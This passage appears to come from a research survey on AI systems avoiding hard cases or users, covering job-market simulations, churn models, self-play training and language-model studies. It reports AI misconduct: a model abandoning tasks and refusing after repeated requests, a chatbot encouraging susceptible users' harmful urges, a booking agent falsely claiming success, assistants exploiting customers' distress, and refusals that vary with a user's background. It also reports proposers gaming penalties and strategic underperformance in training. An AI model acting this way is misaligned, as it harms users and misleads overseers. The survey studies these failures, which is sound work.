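In the full simulation, an agent's reputation can change even when it declines a job. Every agent must bid or train in each round. Training ends in a public test whose score enters the formula, and an agent whose bids all fail also trains and takes a test. The average $a$ also changes with other agents' results. But an agent can protect its totals in one type of work by winning jobs in another.

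### A market without hard jobs

Chiu and colleagues gave each job a type, a budget and a chance of appearing, but no level of difficulty. In the main experiments, the quality score is the agent's skill in that type of work, with about 5 percent random variation. An agent therefore does a $10 job as well as a $4 job of the same type, and has no harder jobs within a type to avoid. It can concentrate on the types it is best at, but this may leave the other work to agents who are better at it. AI-Work has not tested hard-case avoidance, even though its reputation formula would reward it.

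The simulation could test this with a small change. Each job would have a difficulty that agents see but the public record omits, and harder jobs would get lower quality scores. Suppose an agent has room for one more job and can bid $10 for either an easy one, on which it would score 0.9, or a hard one, on which it would score 0.4. With a flat fee, it would earn $10 for either job, so only the effect on its reputation favours the easy one. With performance pay, it would earn $9 for the easy job and $4 for the hard one. Performance pay helped clients when all jobs were equally hard, but here it could give agents another reason to avoid hard jobs.

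Higher prices might prevent some of this avoidance. AI-Work lets agents bid above a client's budget. An agent on performance pay could ask $22.50 for the hard job, which would earn it the same $9. If every bidder faced the same difficulty and raised its price, the job would cost more but might still get done. Clients who couldn't pay more would be left out, much as if the agents had refused.

An agent might also take hard jobs for the experience. Zhang and colleagues note that low-paid work can be worth accepting if it builds skill. Developers can run many copies of an AI agent, so a hard job need not take time away from easier ones the way it does for a human with 60 hours to work. The copies would still cost money to run, and if they shared one public record, a bad score for one would count against all of them.

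AI-Work offers evidence that markets reward agents that know their own abilities. Chiu and colleagues tested prompts that told agents to assess their own skills, study their rivals or plan ahead, in every combination. Agents whose prompts included self-assessment held an average market share of 14.8 percent, compared with 10.2 percent for the rest. Accurate self-assessment helps an agent set prices and decide when to train, so the higher share is not evidence that these agents avoided hard jobs. But companies that keep their most successful agents would also keep the ones best able to recognise a hard case. Such markets have begun to appear outside simulations. Chiu and colleagues list several websites, launched in early 2026, where AI agents can bid for work or collect bounties, and describe the checks on the agents' quality as limited.

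### The tasks Claude prefers

A model may also favour some tasks when neither money nor reputation is at stake. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and behaviour, describes a test of its task preferences. Anthropic wrote 3,600 tasks, most of them modelled on real requests to Claude, then showed the model two at a time and told it to complete whichever it preferred. It used these choices to give each task an Elo rating, like those given to chess players, and compared the ratings with another model's judgments of how difficult, helpful and harmless the tasks were.

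Difficulty, helpfulness and harmlessness were the three strongest predictors of the choice, and Mythos Preview leaned towards difficult tasks more than any other model in the comparison. This looks like the reverse of avoidance. In contrast, Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) reported a weak preference for easier tasks, according to *do llms have stable preferences*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

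Anthropic's difficulty scale runs from looking up a one-word answer to research-level work, and the difficulty ratings were strongly correlated with complexity (0.83) and novelty (0.76). Anthropic reads the result as a preference for substantial tasks over trivial ones, but a substantial task isn't necessarily one the model is likely to fail. For example, one of Mythos Preview's favourite tasks was helping a worried pet owner understand a dog's blood test, which it could presumably do well. Anthropic didn't compare the model's choices with its success rate, and it attached no penalty to failure. The test therefore measures preference and can't show how the model would choose if its pay depended on the outcome.

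The preferences could still leave useful work undone. When Anthropic asked the model which tasks would be most helpful, the resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.48 with its ranking by preference. In one comparison, the model chose designing an art experience about an animal's senses over designing a cheap water filter, though it acknowledged that the filter was more useful. Its preference ranking changed much less when Anthropic said that other agents would complete the leftover tasks. A model that chose tasks mainly to get the work done might have ranked them quite differently, since another agent would have built the filter.

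Eleos AI Research, an outside group that assessed two earlier versions of the model for Anthropic, found that the model said it preferred complex and creative tasks but didn't pick them over simple and concrete ones when it had to choose. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own test, in which the model also had to do the task it chose. The disagreement may be due to the different model versions and sets of tasks, but until someone explains it, the model's preference for difficult tasks remains uncertain.

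However, several Anthropic employees reported that Mythos Preview had given up on a task, claiming that it was too difficult and that it didn't want to continue, and kept refusing after several more messages. Anthropic's monitoring missed these cases, but the company heard of them often enough to suspect that they weren't isolated. It gives no count and doesn't say whether the model could have finished the work. A model that picks the harder of two tasks in a survey may still abandon a hard task halfway through, so testing its preferences at the start of a job is a poor substitute for recording which jobs it completes.

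## Systems whose reward depends on who their users are

An agent can influence what work it gets by affecting which users come back, even if it has no list of jobs to choose from. If a news app is bad at predicting what some readers will click on, and those readers stop using it, its predictions become more accurate on average even though it has learned nothing. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They define *auto-induced distributional shift* as a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour, which can be a change in who uses the system or in what the same users want.

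Designers sometimes want such a shift. A collision alarm that works changes its own data by making collisions rarer, as intended. But the designers of a news app want better predictions for their existing readers, not a higher score from different readers. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if it exists but training doesn't lead the system to act on it. They built two very simple tests, which they call unit tests, to find out which training methods keep the incentive to cause such shifts hidden.

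### A game against one's own last move

One test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. In each round the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that move and the one before.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last round, defecting earns it half a point more now than cooperating. But having cooperated last round is worth a full point more than having defected, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperating represents giving up some reward with the present user so that an easier user comes next. Despite the name, the designers don't want this behaviour, so an agent passes the test if it defects.

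Krueger and colleagues trained the agent with a policy gradient that counted only the current round's reward. Defecting always earns more in the current round, so training pushes the agent towards defecting, which is how it passes the test. A language model that doesn't choose its prompts and is scored on one answer at a time is protected in the same way.

In the other test, a system predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops being random in the next round. This adds at least 0.25 to the current loss, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the next round's loss by more than it adds. Ordinary training doesn't account for the later gain, so the system learns to predict zero for both, which passes the test.

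### How an outer loop finds the incentive

Developers often train many copies of a system and keep the best. Population-based training (PBT) does this automatically. After a fixed number of steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20 percent of copies with duplicates of the best-scoring 20 percent and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. When Krueger and colleagues added PBT, agents often failed both tests, although each copy still trained only on its current reward.

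PBT compares copies by their latest reward, and in the game that reward depends partly on the previous move. A copy that has cooperated twice in a row gets 0, while one that has defected twice gets −0.5. PBT therefore duplicates the cooperator, even though the cooperator would have earned more in that round by defecting. Failures were most common with short intervals between selections and with large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative copy.

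An outer loop that adds up rewards over several rounds can also expose the incentive. The researchers replaced PBT with a second policy gradient that maximised the total reward over an interval, and agents failed whenever the interval was longer than one round.

Q-learning can fail without any outer loop. In this test, a Q-learning agent keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. Suppose that a fraction $m$ of its moves, of either kind, repeat the previous move. The averages for defecting and cooperating are then

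$$Q(D) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-m) - \tfrac{1}{2}m = \tfrac{1}{2} - m, \qquad Q(C) = -(1-m) = m - 1$$

If each move is unrelated to the one before, $m$ is one half and defecting looks better by half a point. If the agent repeats its previous move more than three-quarters of the time, cooperating looks better, because the average for each move includes the effect of the move before it. The agent learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only after the researchers gave it an invented memory of a bad defection and started it as if it had just cooperated. Without that start it always learned to defect, so the evidence against PBT is much stronger than the evidence against Q-learning.

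### Swapping environments

Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping* to remove the incentive. They run one copy of the environment per agent and move each agent to the next copy after every round. An agent that cooperates still gives up half a point, but the full point goes to whichever agent arrives next. Since PBT selects agents by comparing them, cooperating then helps a rival. The number of environments must exceed the number of rounds between selections, so that PBT compares the scores before any agent returns to an environment it has improved.

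Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour in both tests to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, and no Q-learning agent settled on cooperating. Swapping worked less well with ten agents and selection after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

Krueger and colleagues then tried a less artificial case, a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step one user arrives, with more loyal types arriving more often, and a small neural network picks the article for the top of the page. Users of that type become more loyal if they like that type of article, and their interest in it grows whether they like it or not. The researchers ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without. Each trial used 20 recommenders, and in the PBT trials, PBT selected among them for accuracy every ten steps.

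The user base typically shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps. The researchers built the simulation so that recommendations change the audience, so this shrinkage alone is not evidence of an incentive. With population-based training (PBT), accuracy rose faster than without it, the user base changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, PBT was associated with larger shifts above 60 percent accuracy and smaller shifts below it. Recommenders may have to be fairly accurate before selection can favour the ones that reshape their audience.

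In this simulation, context swapping had no significant effect on the shifts under PBT, and without PBT it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues believe the method doesn't suit the simulation because the copies of the user population drift apart, so the best recommendations for one copy are no longer the best for another. Real groups of users also differ from one another, so success in the simple game is weak evidence of how well swapping would work in a product.

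The simulation also tests hard-case avoidance only indirectly, because the researchers measured how far the mix of users shifted, not whether the types that disappeared were the hardest to predict.

### Losing users without an incentive

A service can lose its hardest users even if nothing in its training rewards their departure. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe users who belong to several groups and decide after each round whether to stay. If $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, then

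$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k$$

Here $R_k$ is the model's average loss on users in the group, $\nu(R_k)$ is the share of them who stay, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. The share who stay falls as the loss rises.

Suppose a service succeeds in 90 percent of easy cases and 40 percent of hard ones, as in the 100-case example, and the share of users in each group who stay each round equals the success rate. The service starts with 600 users who have easy problems and 400 who have hard ones, and each round 60 users join the easy group and 40 join the hard group. The easy group stays at 600 because 60 leave and 60 join. The hard group falls to 400 × 0.4 + 40 = 200 after one round, then to 120 and 88, and levels off at about 67.

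Meanwhile, the service's average success rate rises from 70 percent to 77.5, 81.7 and then 83.6 percent, and eventually approaches 85 percent, although no user gets better help than before. The number of successes per round falls from 700 to about 567. Someone who watched only the average would think the service was improving.

Comparing versions of a product is an outer loop much like PBT, and departures can also mislead a company that does this. Suppose a second version is as good as the first for easy users but helps only 20 percent of hard users, and each version keeps its own users from round to round.

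| Round | Average success, version that helps 40% of hard users | Average success, version that helps 20% of hard users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| 1 | 77.5% | 78.3% |
| 2 | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| 3 | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| Long run | 85.0% | 84.6% |

The second version is worse for hard users and no better for anyone else, yet it scores higher from round 1 to round 4 because its hard users leave sooner. A company that chose between the versions in that period would keep the wrong one. Swapping the users after the initial round would prevent this mistake. The first version would then serve the 600 easy and 120 hard users the second had kept, and score 81.7 percent, while the second would serve 600 easy and 200 hard users and score 72.5 percent. Fixed benchmarks, like those Cursor runs before releasing a new Composer checkpoint, also avoid the problem, because a change of users can't alter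 the test questions.

The model in each version so far has stayed the same, but Hashimoto and colleagues retrain theirs every round on the remaining users, which can turn a tiny difference between groups into a large one. In their simplest example, the model outputs a single number. Users in one group want −1, users in the other want +1, and the loss is the squared distance. With equal groups, the best output is 0 and everyone has a loss of 1. If one group is larger than its equal share by a small fraction ε and the other is smaller by the same fraction, the best output moves towards the larger group by ε. The larger group's loss becomes $(1-\varepsilon)^2$ and the smaller group's becomes $(1+\varepsilon)^2$.

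If the share of users who stay is $e^{-R}$, the larger group keeps about $e^{-1}(1+2\varepsilon)$ of its members and the smaller group about $e^{-1}(1-2\varepsilon)$. Since the larger group also started with more members, the imbalance among those who stay is about $3\varepsilon$. Newcomers arrive equally in both groups and dilute the imbalance, but each round still multiplies it by $3/e$, or about 1.10.

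Hashimoto and colleagues found the same instability in a simulated sorting task where 1,000 newcomers joined each of two groups every round. A single dividing line could serve both groups well, and the model found it at first. Random fluctuations then left one group slightly smaller, and the model became more accurate for the larger group but less accurate for the smaller one. In most runs, the smaller group's accuracy dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds, and by round 500 almost none of the data came from that group.

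This is neglect rather than hard-case avoidance, because training never rewards the model when a user leaves and only fits it to the people who remain. If a company saw its average rise and one group of users shrink, it couldn't tell from those two facts whether its model neglected those users or had been selected for losing them. To find out, it would have to change how it chose between versions of the model and see whether fewer people left.

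### Training for the worst-served group

Hashimoto and colleagues propose guarding against a high loss in any group instead of minimising the average loss. A company often doesn't know which users belong to which group, but their method, *distributionally robust optimisation*, needs only the size of the smallest group worth protecting, as a share of all users. It minimises the loss under the worst reweighting of the data within a certain distance of the original. If that distance is large enough, this worst-case loss is at least as high as the average loss of any group of the chosen size or larger, so reducing it also limits the loss of the worst-served group.

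In practice, the developer picks a cut-off η and trains the model to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\ell - \eta\big)_+^2\Big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. With η = 0.2, an example with a loss of 0.1 has no effect on training, while one with a loss of 0.6 contributes 0.16. The model can no longer improve its score by becoming slightly better for people it already serves well.

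In the sorting task, this kept the smaller group's accuracy at about 80 percent. Even when that group made up only 1 percent of the data, its accuracy was 75 percent. Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that no group's share of users falls below the chosen minimum if the worst-case loss stays low enough in every round, though they say this condition is hard to verify in practice.

For a test with people, the researchers built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets, some in African American English and some in Standard American English. They trained five systems in the ordinary way and five with the robust method, each on a different mix of the two dialects. A thousand online workers each used one of the systems to retype ten tweets in one dialect, then rated it and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers in the retention equation to simulate what would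 happen over time.

For African American English, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English. A user who stays with probability 0.7 each round remains for 3.3 rounds on average, compared with 6.7 rounds at 0.85, so with the same steady flow of newcomers the group would eventually be twice as large.

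However, nobody actually left. The workers only said what they would do, and the researchers assigned them a dialect regardless of how they wrote themselves. The experiment shows that the training method changed how satisfied people were, but the researchers calculated the group's growth rather than observing it.

The method has other weaknesses, some of which Hashimoto and colleagues point out. It treats any set of examples with high losses as a possible minority, including mistaken data or examples an attacker has planted. They also advise against using it for decisions such as loans, where the group it protects may not have suffered discrimination. Extra effort on users with high losses may add little value, since some users' problems are close to impossible. Users who have already left have no effect on training, so a company would have to use the method before they leave.

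### Language models that pick out a few users

A language model must be able to recognise hard users to avoid them, whether it does so deliberately or because of its training. There is good evidence that models can learn to single out a small group of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on simulated user feedback, which another language model generated as the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down.

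In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as a temptation to use drugs. Most users rated sound advice highly, but the researchers made some users susceptible, which meant that those users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the urge. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage them and give everyone else appropriate advice. It used background details in the conversation that hinted at the user's character. The result held when the researchers left out any statement that the susceptible users were gullible.

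Ordinary checks could easily miss this. On standard tests of flattery and toxic language, the model trained on users of whom 2 percent were susceptible scored no differently from the original. Reading a random sample of conversations would help only if the sample was large. If the harm occurs in 2 percent of conversations, a reviewer who reads 100 of them has a 13 percent chance of finding no harmful ones.

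The therapy result is an example of targeting users, not turning them away. The model gained by engaging with susceptible users because they gave good ratings. Its reward covered a single conversation and did not depend on whether the user came back.

Another of the settings comes closer to avoidance. Users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always returned an error that the users couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it hadn't tried, or to cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether the weather was good enough. When Williams and colleagues used a second language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the false claims stopped, but the model being trained learned to talk users out of booking instead.

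So a language model can learn to steer users away from a request it has failed to fulfil. This still isn't quite hard-case avoidance, because no attempt could have succeeded. The user lost out by not hearing about the error, since knowing about it would have given them a reason to book elsewhere. The model also steered people away from a task, not from the service.

These experiments used small, now old models and simulated users. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They also tried training over up to ten turns, where early effort with a user could bring more reward later, but training became unstable and the harmful behaviour did not clearly increase.

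Much newer models can adapt to a single sentence about the user. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as a company's customer assistant across 540 everyday decisions. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended on its own, then gave it a hidden instruction to promote the other. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money could choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without the instruction, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials. With it, the assistant cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

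Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's option, and 12 of them used a customer's distress or money trouble to do so. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, which promoted it in at most 2.1 percent of replies. Jiang and colleagues compared each customer with one who had said the opposite, for example that money was no issue. Among nine open models, mentioning money trouble raised the rate of such exploitation by 10.4 percentage points, and mentioning distress raised it by 6.7. When customers said they knew little about the subject, the rate fell by 3.4 points, so not every sign of vulnerability led to more exploitation.

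A company's instruction caused this behaviour, not a reward in training. One version of the instruction promised the model 100 points for each customer it won over and told it to consider the customer's fears, but the points existed only in the text. With that version, 69.3 percent of replies promoted the company's option, compared with 54.1 percent with the plain instruction. The study shows that current models can treat users differently depending on what those users disclose, and selection could exploit this ability.

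### Refusals that vary with the user

Some language models have refused to answer certain users more often than other users. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three models 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They put a short biography of the user before each question, varying the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. The table gives the share of questions each model refused to answer.

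| Model | No biography | American, less educated | Foreign, highly educated | Foreign, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | 3.01% | 3.77% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.55% | 0.60% | 1.83% |

Claude was the only model that refused more often, and it did so only when the user was both foreign and less educated. It told some of these users that a question was too technical for someone with their life experience, although it answered the same questions correctly for other people. In another comparison, Poole-Dayan and colleagues used biographies that differed only in education and country. Claude answered 95.6 percent of the science questions correctly without a biography, 91.7 percent for a less educated American and 69.3 percent for a less educated Iranian. GPT-4's accuracy did not change significantly.

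The biographies were close to caricature. One, written in broken English, described a villager called Alexei who liked fishing and old cars. The researchers acknowledge that such biographies may have exaggerated the results. People also rarely describe themselves before asking a question, though an assistant that remembers past conversations might hold similar information.

No one has shown that rewards based on user outcomes caused these refusals. The models received no reward in the experiment, and nobody had trained them on whether such users ended up better off. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that the refusals come from prejudice in the training text and from human raters who taught the model to withhold an answer when it might mislead someone. They tested neither explanation. If the explanation about raters is right, the mechanism would resemble the rewards for saying "I don't know",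 except that the model would be declining because of who asked.

All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and more recent tests suggest that outright refusal has become rare. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to models in nine languages and counted refusals among each model's 400 answers per language. GPT-4o refused 2 percent of the time in Zulu, 1.5 percent in Swahili and never in English. The newer GPT-5.4 refused about two of the 3,600 questions, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. These tests varied the language of the question but gave the models no information about the user's education, so they don't repeat the earlier experiment on newer models.

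Differences in quality are harder to rule out. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) reports that four leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did about as well on multiple-choice questions in Persian as in English. The gap was at most 2.5 percentage points and not statistically significant across the models. But *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that on open-ended questions, answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than answers in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. Multiple-choice questions may not reveal differences in how full or useful answers are.

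Fluency matters within English too. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at several levels of skill, then collected answers from 34 open models. They rated several aspects of each prompt's English on a four-point scale. For each one-point improvement in an aspect, the quality of the answer rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Going from the worst to the best level of one aspect would therefore add 0.12 to 0.42 points. Some of this may reflect how clearly the prompt stated the request, because one aspect was how well it developed its ideas. The answers were also scored by a language model, which agreed only moderately with human raters.

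A gap of this size could start the loop that Hashimoto and colleagues describe, if people who get worse answers use the assistant less and developers then train on the conversations that remain. Zhou and colleagues looked only at the first answer to each request, so their results don't show whether less fluent users persist, rephrase or give up.

### Has a language model learned to drive hard users away?

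None of these studies shows a language model learning to drive away users because they are hard to help. The simulated recommender shows that selection can speed up a change of audience, and the booking experiment shows that training can teach a language model to deflect a request. But no one in these studies trained a language model whose score would rise if a difficult user left. The studies also include no data from a deployed assistant on which users left and how it had treated them. Companies hold such data and have little reason to publish it, so the absence of a public example is weak evidence that language models don't learn to do this.

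A direct test would be fairly cheap in simulation. Researchers could give several versions of a language model a mix of users with easy and hard problems, and make each user's chance of returning depend on the help they received. After a few rounds, they would keep the versions with the highest average rating and repeat the process. A control group of versions would go through the same selection but swap users after every round. If users with hard problems left faster only where versions kept their own users, the selection rule would be the likely cause.

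The researchers would also have to follow the simulated users who left, to see whether they had given up on problems the model could have solved or had found better help elsewhere.

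## Systems that write their own training problems

A system that writes its own training problems controls its case mix directly, whereas a system that serves users can only influence who comes back. The usual method is *self-play*, in which a *proposer* writes problems and a *solver* earns a reward for answering them correctly. One language model can play both roles, or each role can have its own model. Developers hope this will supply practice problems that get harder as the solver improves, without humans having to write them.

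The proposer's reward affects which problems it writes. It would do best by writing trivial problems such as 1 + 1 if its reward were the solver's success rate, and impossible ones if it were the failure rate. Two systems from 2025 give the proposer no reward for problems at either extreme.

### Paying for the right difficulty

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model write and solve small programming tasks. To solve a task, the model must predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program from examples of what it should do. A computer runs the code to check the answer, so grading doesn't depend on the model's judgment. If the model solves a task in a share $s$ of its attempts, it earns a reward of $1-s$ for writing that task, except that it earns 0 when $s$ is 0.

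*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained two copies of the same base model, one as proposer and one as solver, on maths questions without an answer key. The solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If $p$ is the share of answers that match it, the proposer earns $1 - 2|p - \tfrac{1}{2}|$, minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. The table leaves out that penalty and treats $p$ as the solve rate.

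| Solve rate | Paid for success | Paid for failure | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero's rule seems to favour problems that are almost impossible, but the proposer's pay depends on the rate observed in a limited number of attempts. If the true solve rate is $s$ and the solver makes $n$ attempts, the proposer earns on average

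$$(1-s) - (1-s)^n$$

The second term is the chance that every attempt fails, in which case the proposer gets nothing. With eight attempts, a problem with a true solve rate of 0.1 goes unsolved 43 percent of the time and earns the proposer 0.47 points on average, slightly less than a problem with a rate of 0.5. The average reward is highest for a problem that the solver gets right about 26 percent of the time. With 100 attempts, that rate would drop to about 4.5 percent.

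Keeping the solver's reward separate from the proposer's also matters. Zhao and colleagues write the system's overall goal as the proposer's reward plus a weight $w$ times the solver's. For a problem that the solver sometimes gets right, the total is $(1-s) + ws$, where $s$ is the solver's success rate. With $w = 1$, the total is 1 for every such problem and also for a trivial one, so it creates no incentive to propose harder problems. With $w$ above 1, trivial problems score highest. The training algorithm avoids this by crediting each proposal only with the proposer's reward, which it compares with a separate baseline for that role and type of task. A single model can therefore play both roles, and earn more as a solver when problems are easy, without being trained to write easy problems.

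### Harder problems and better solvers

The published results show no drift towards easy problems. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of R-Zero's first three rounds and took GPT-4o's answers as correct. A solver frozen after the first round got 59 percent of the first round's questions right, 53 percent of the second's and 47 percent of the third's. With samples this size, the true fall from the first round to the third could be about 2 to 22 percentage points. *V-Zero* (2026), which applies self-play to questions about images, and *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) also report that questions got harder over training.

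The solvers improved too, at least at first. Absolute Zero raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on coding and maths tests from 40.2 to 50.4 percent. R-Zero raised the maths average of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model by about 6.5 points over three rounds.

It is less clear how much of this came from the proposer's reward. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, starting from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, its average rose from 39.8 to 45.4 percent, compared with 46.8 percent when they trained both roles. About four-fifths of the gain therefore didn't need the reward. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a rerun with the coder version, in which rewarding the proposer helped on coding (56.9 percent against 55.0) but not on maths (47.7 against 48.0). The solver-only figures come from a single run. In R-Zero, the 4-billion-parameter model gained only about 2.4 points with an untrained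 proposer, so the reward seems to have mattered more there. The 8-billion-parameter model gained about 5 points with a trained proposer and 3.5 with an untrained one.

Even if a training set did get easier, the proposer's reward might not be the cause. Designers often start with easy problems and add harder ones as the solver improves, which isn't avoidance because the hard problems still arrive on the designer's schedule. A proposer that follows its reward has no such schedule, and training makes it write more of the kinds of problems that received high rewards. Comparing its problems with those of an untrained proposer would show how much the reward had changed them. A model could also strategically hold back during training to influence what it learns. *Exploration Hacking*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes this as a possible failure of reward-based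 training for sufficiently capable models.

### Why a solve rate can't tell difficulty from noise

A solve rate measures how often the solver's answers match the key, but it doesn't show why the other answers differ. Suppose that five of ten answers to a question agree. The solver may have partly learned to solve a sound problem. Or the question may be ambiguous. For example, it may ask how many whole numbers lie between 1 and 10 without saying whether to count the ends, so that five answers are 8 and five are 10. The five matching answers may also all contain the same mistake. R-Zero's formula gives the proposer a full point in all three cases.

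Running code to get the answer key prevents wrong labels but not lucky guesses. For example, a program could scramble a long number over thousands of steps and return whether the result is even. A solver that couldn't follow the steps would still guess correctly half the time, and Absolute Zero's rule would give the proposer 0.5 points for a task that taught the solver nothing. More attempts would measure the success rate more precisely but wouldn't show that it came from guessing.

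Majority answers are also least reliable on the questions that R-Zero's reward favours. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) reports a test of Qwen3-4B on 29,434 problems with known answers, with eight attempts at each. Where at least half of the attempts agreed, the most common answer was right 87 percent of the time. On problems where no more than three-quarters agreed, that fell to 69 percent. The accuracy of R-Zero's own majority answers, again judged by GPT-4o, fell from 79 to 63 percent over three rounds as the questions got harder. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on a wrong majority answer can make that answer more common, so that it wins the next vote by a larger margin.

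A solver can also look certain because it gives the same wrong answer on every attempt. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) compares majority votes on multiple-choice questions about videos with answers computed by code. In 14.8 percent of 7,420 sets of eight attempts, all eight agreed on the same wrong option. R-Zero's formula would treat such a question as too easy and give it no reward, and the filter that selects questions for the solver would drop it. The solver would then get no practice on the questions where its wrong answers are most consistent, much as if the system were avoiding them. Keeping these questions wouldn't help, because R-Zero has no way to find the right answers.

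### Questions that only look hard

*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by R-Zero's lead author, found that many of R-Zero's questions had no proper answer. GPT-5.6-Sol judged 200 questions from each of five rounds, and the share it rated valid fell from 76.5 percent in the first round to 39.5 percent in the fifth. The rest had faults such as missing conditions or contradictory assumptions. A solver's score also falls when a question has no right answer, so faulty questions may explain some of the apparent rise in difficulty over R-Zero's first three rounds.

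R-Zero's filter made this worse. In the fifth round, only 27.6 percent of the questions that passed it were valid, and an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. The filter keeps only questions with a middling level of agreement among the solver's answers, and Huang and colleagues had expected it to remove ambiguous questions because their answers would be widely scattered. The filter still had some value over the first few rounds, since removing it lowered the solver's maths average from 49.1 to 47.4 percent.

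To test whether invalid questions harm training, Li and colleagues trained the same base model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. The original version contained 507 invalid questions. In the other, GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them while trying to keep their difficulty about the same. The model averaged 46.2 percent on maths tests before training, 46.5 percent after training on the original set and 49.9 percent after training on the repaired set. The invalid questions therefore cancelled nearly all the benefit of the 766 valid ones. Repair by a much stronger model may have improved the questions in other ways too, but the result is good evidence that their quality mattered.

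The proposer also evaded the penalty for repetition. By the fifth round, the five most common types of question made up 69 percent of the training set, up from 17 percent in the first. R-Zero detects repeats by comparing wording, so a question with new numbers or notation can count as new. In one sample, this method split the most common type into 22 groups, which greatly reduced the penalty because it depends on the size of a question's group.

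R-Zero's maths average fell over ten rounds to 34.6 percent, well below its starting score. By then, the majority answer was right on about 2 percent of the valid questions.

A reliable answer key doesn't fully solve the problem. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested their method in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs in which a computer can check every step. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, they argue that over long runs the proposer ends up proposing artificially complex problems that don't help the solver. They add a third role, a guide that scores problems on how natural they are and how relevant to target problems the solver hasn't yet solved. With this guide, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems after 200 rounds than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each.

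*Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses the term "spurious difficulty" for faulty questions that appear hard. It suggests rewarding the proposer for a solver's failures only after a separate verifier has accepted the problem. This addresses invalid problems, but a solver may still learn little from a valid one.

*CompassPlay* describes a reward meant to measure a problem's usefulness directly. The reward is higher when training on the problem would change the solver in a direction similar to the change that would most help on a set of reference problems. This beat Absolute Zero's reward by 1.5 percentage points on coding and 2.7 on maths. But in theorem proving, the proposer saw the theorem whose proof served as the reference, and it learned to copy that theorem. By step 75, 96 percent of its eligible problems were near copies, many with only the names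 changed. Under a reward based on the failure rate, near copies had fallen below 1 percent by step 40, so the copying problem came with the new reward. The researchers had to add a novelty factor to suppress it.

### A solver that can reject questions

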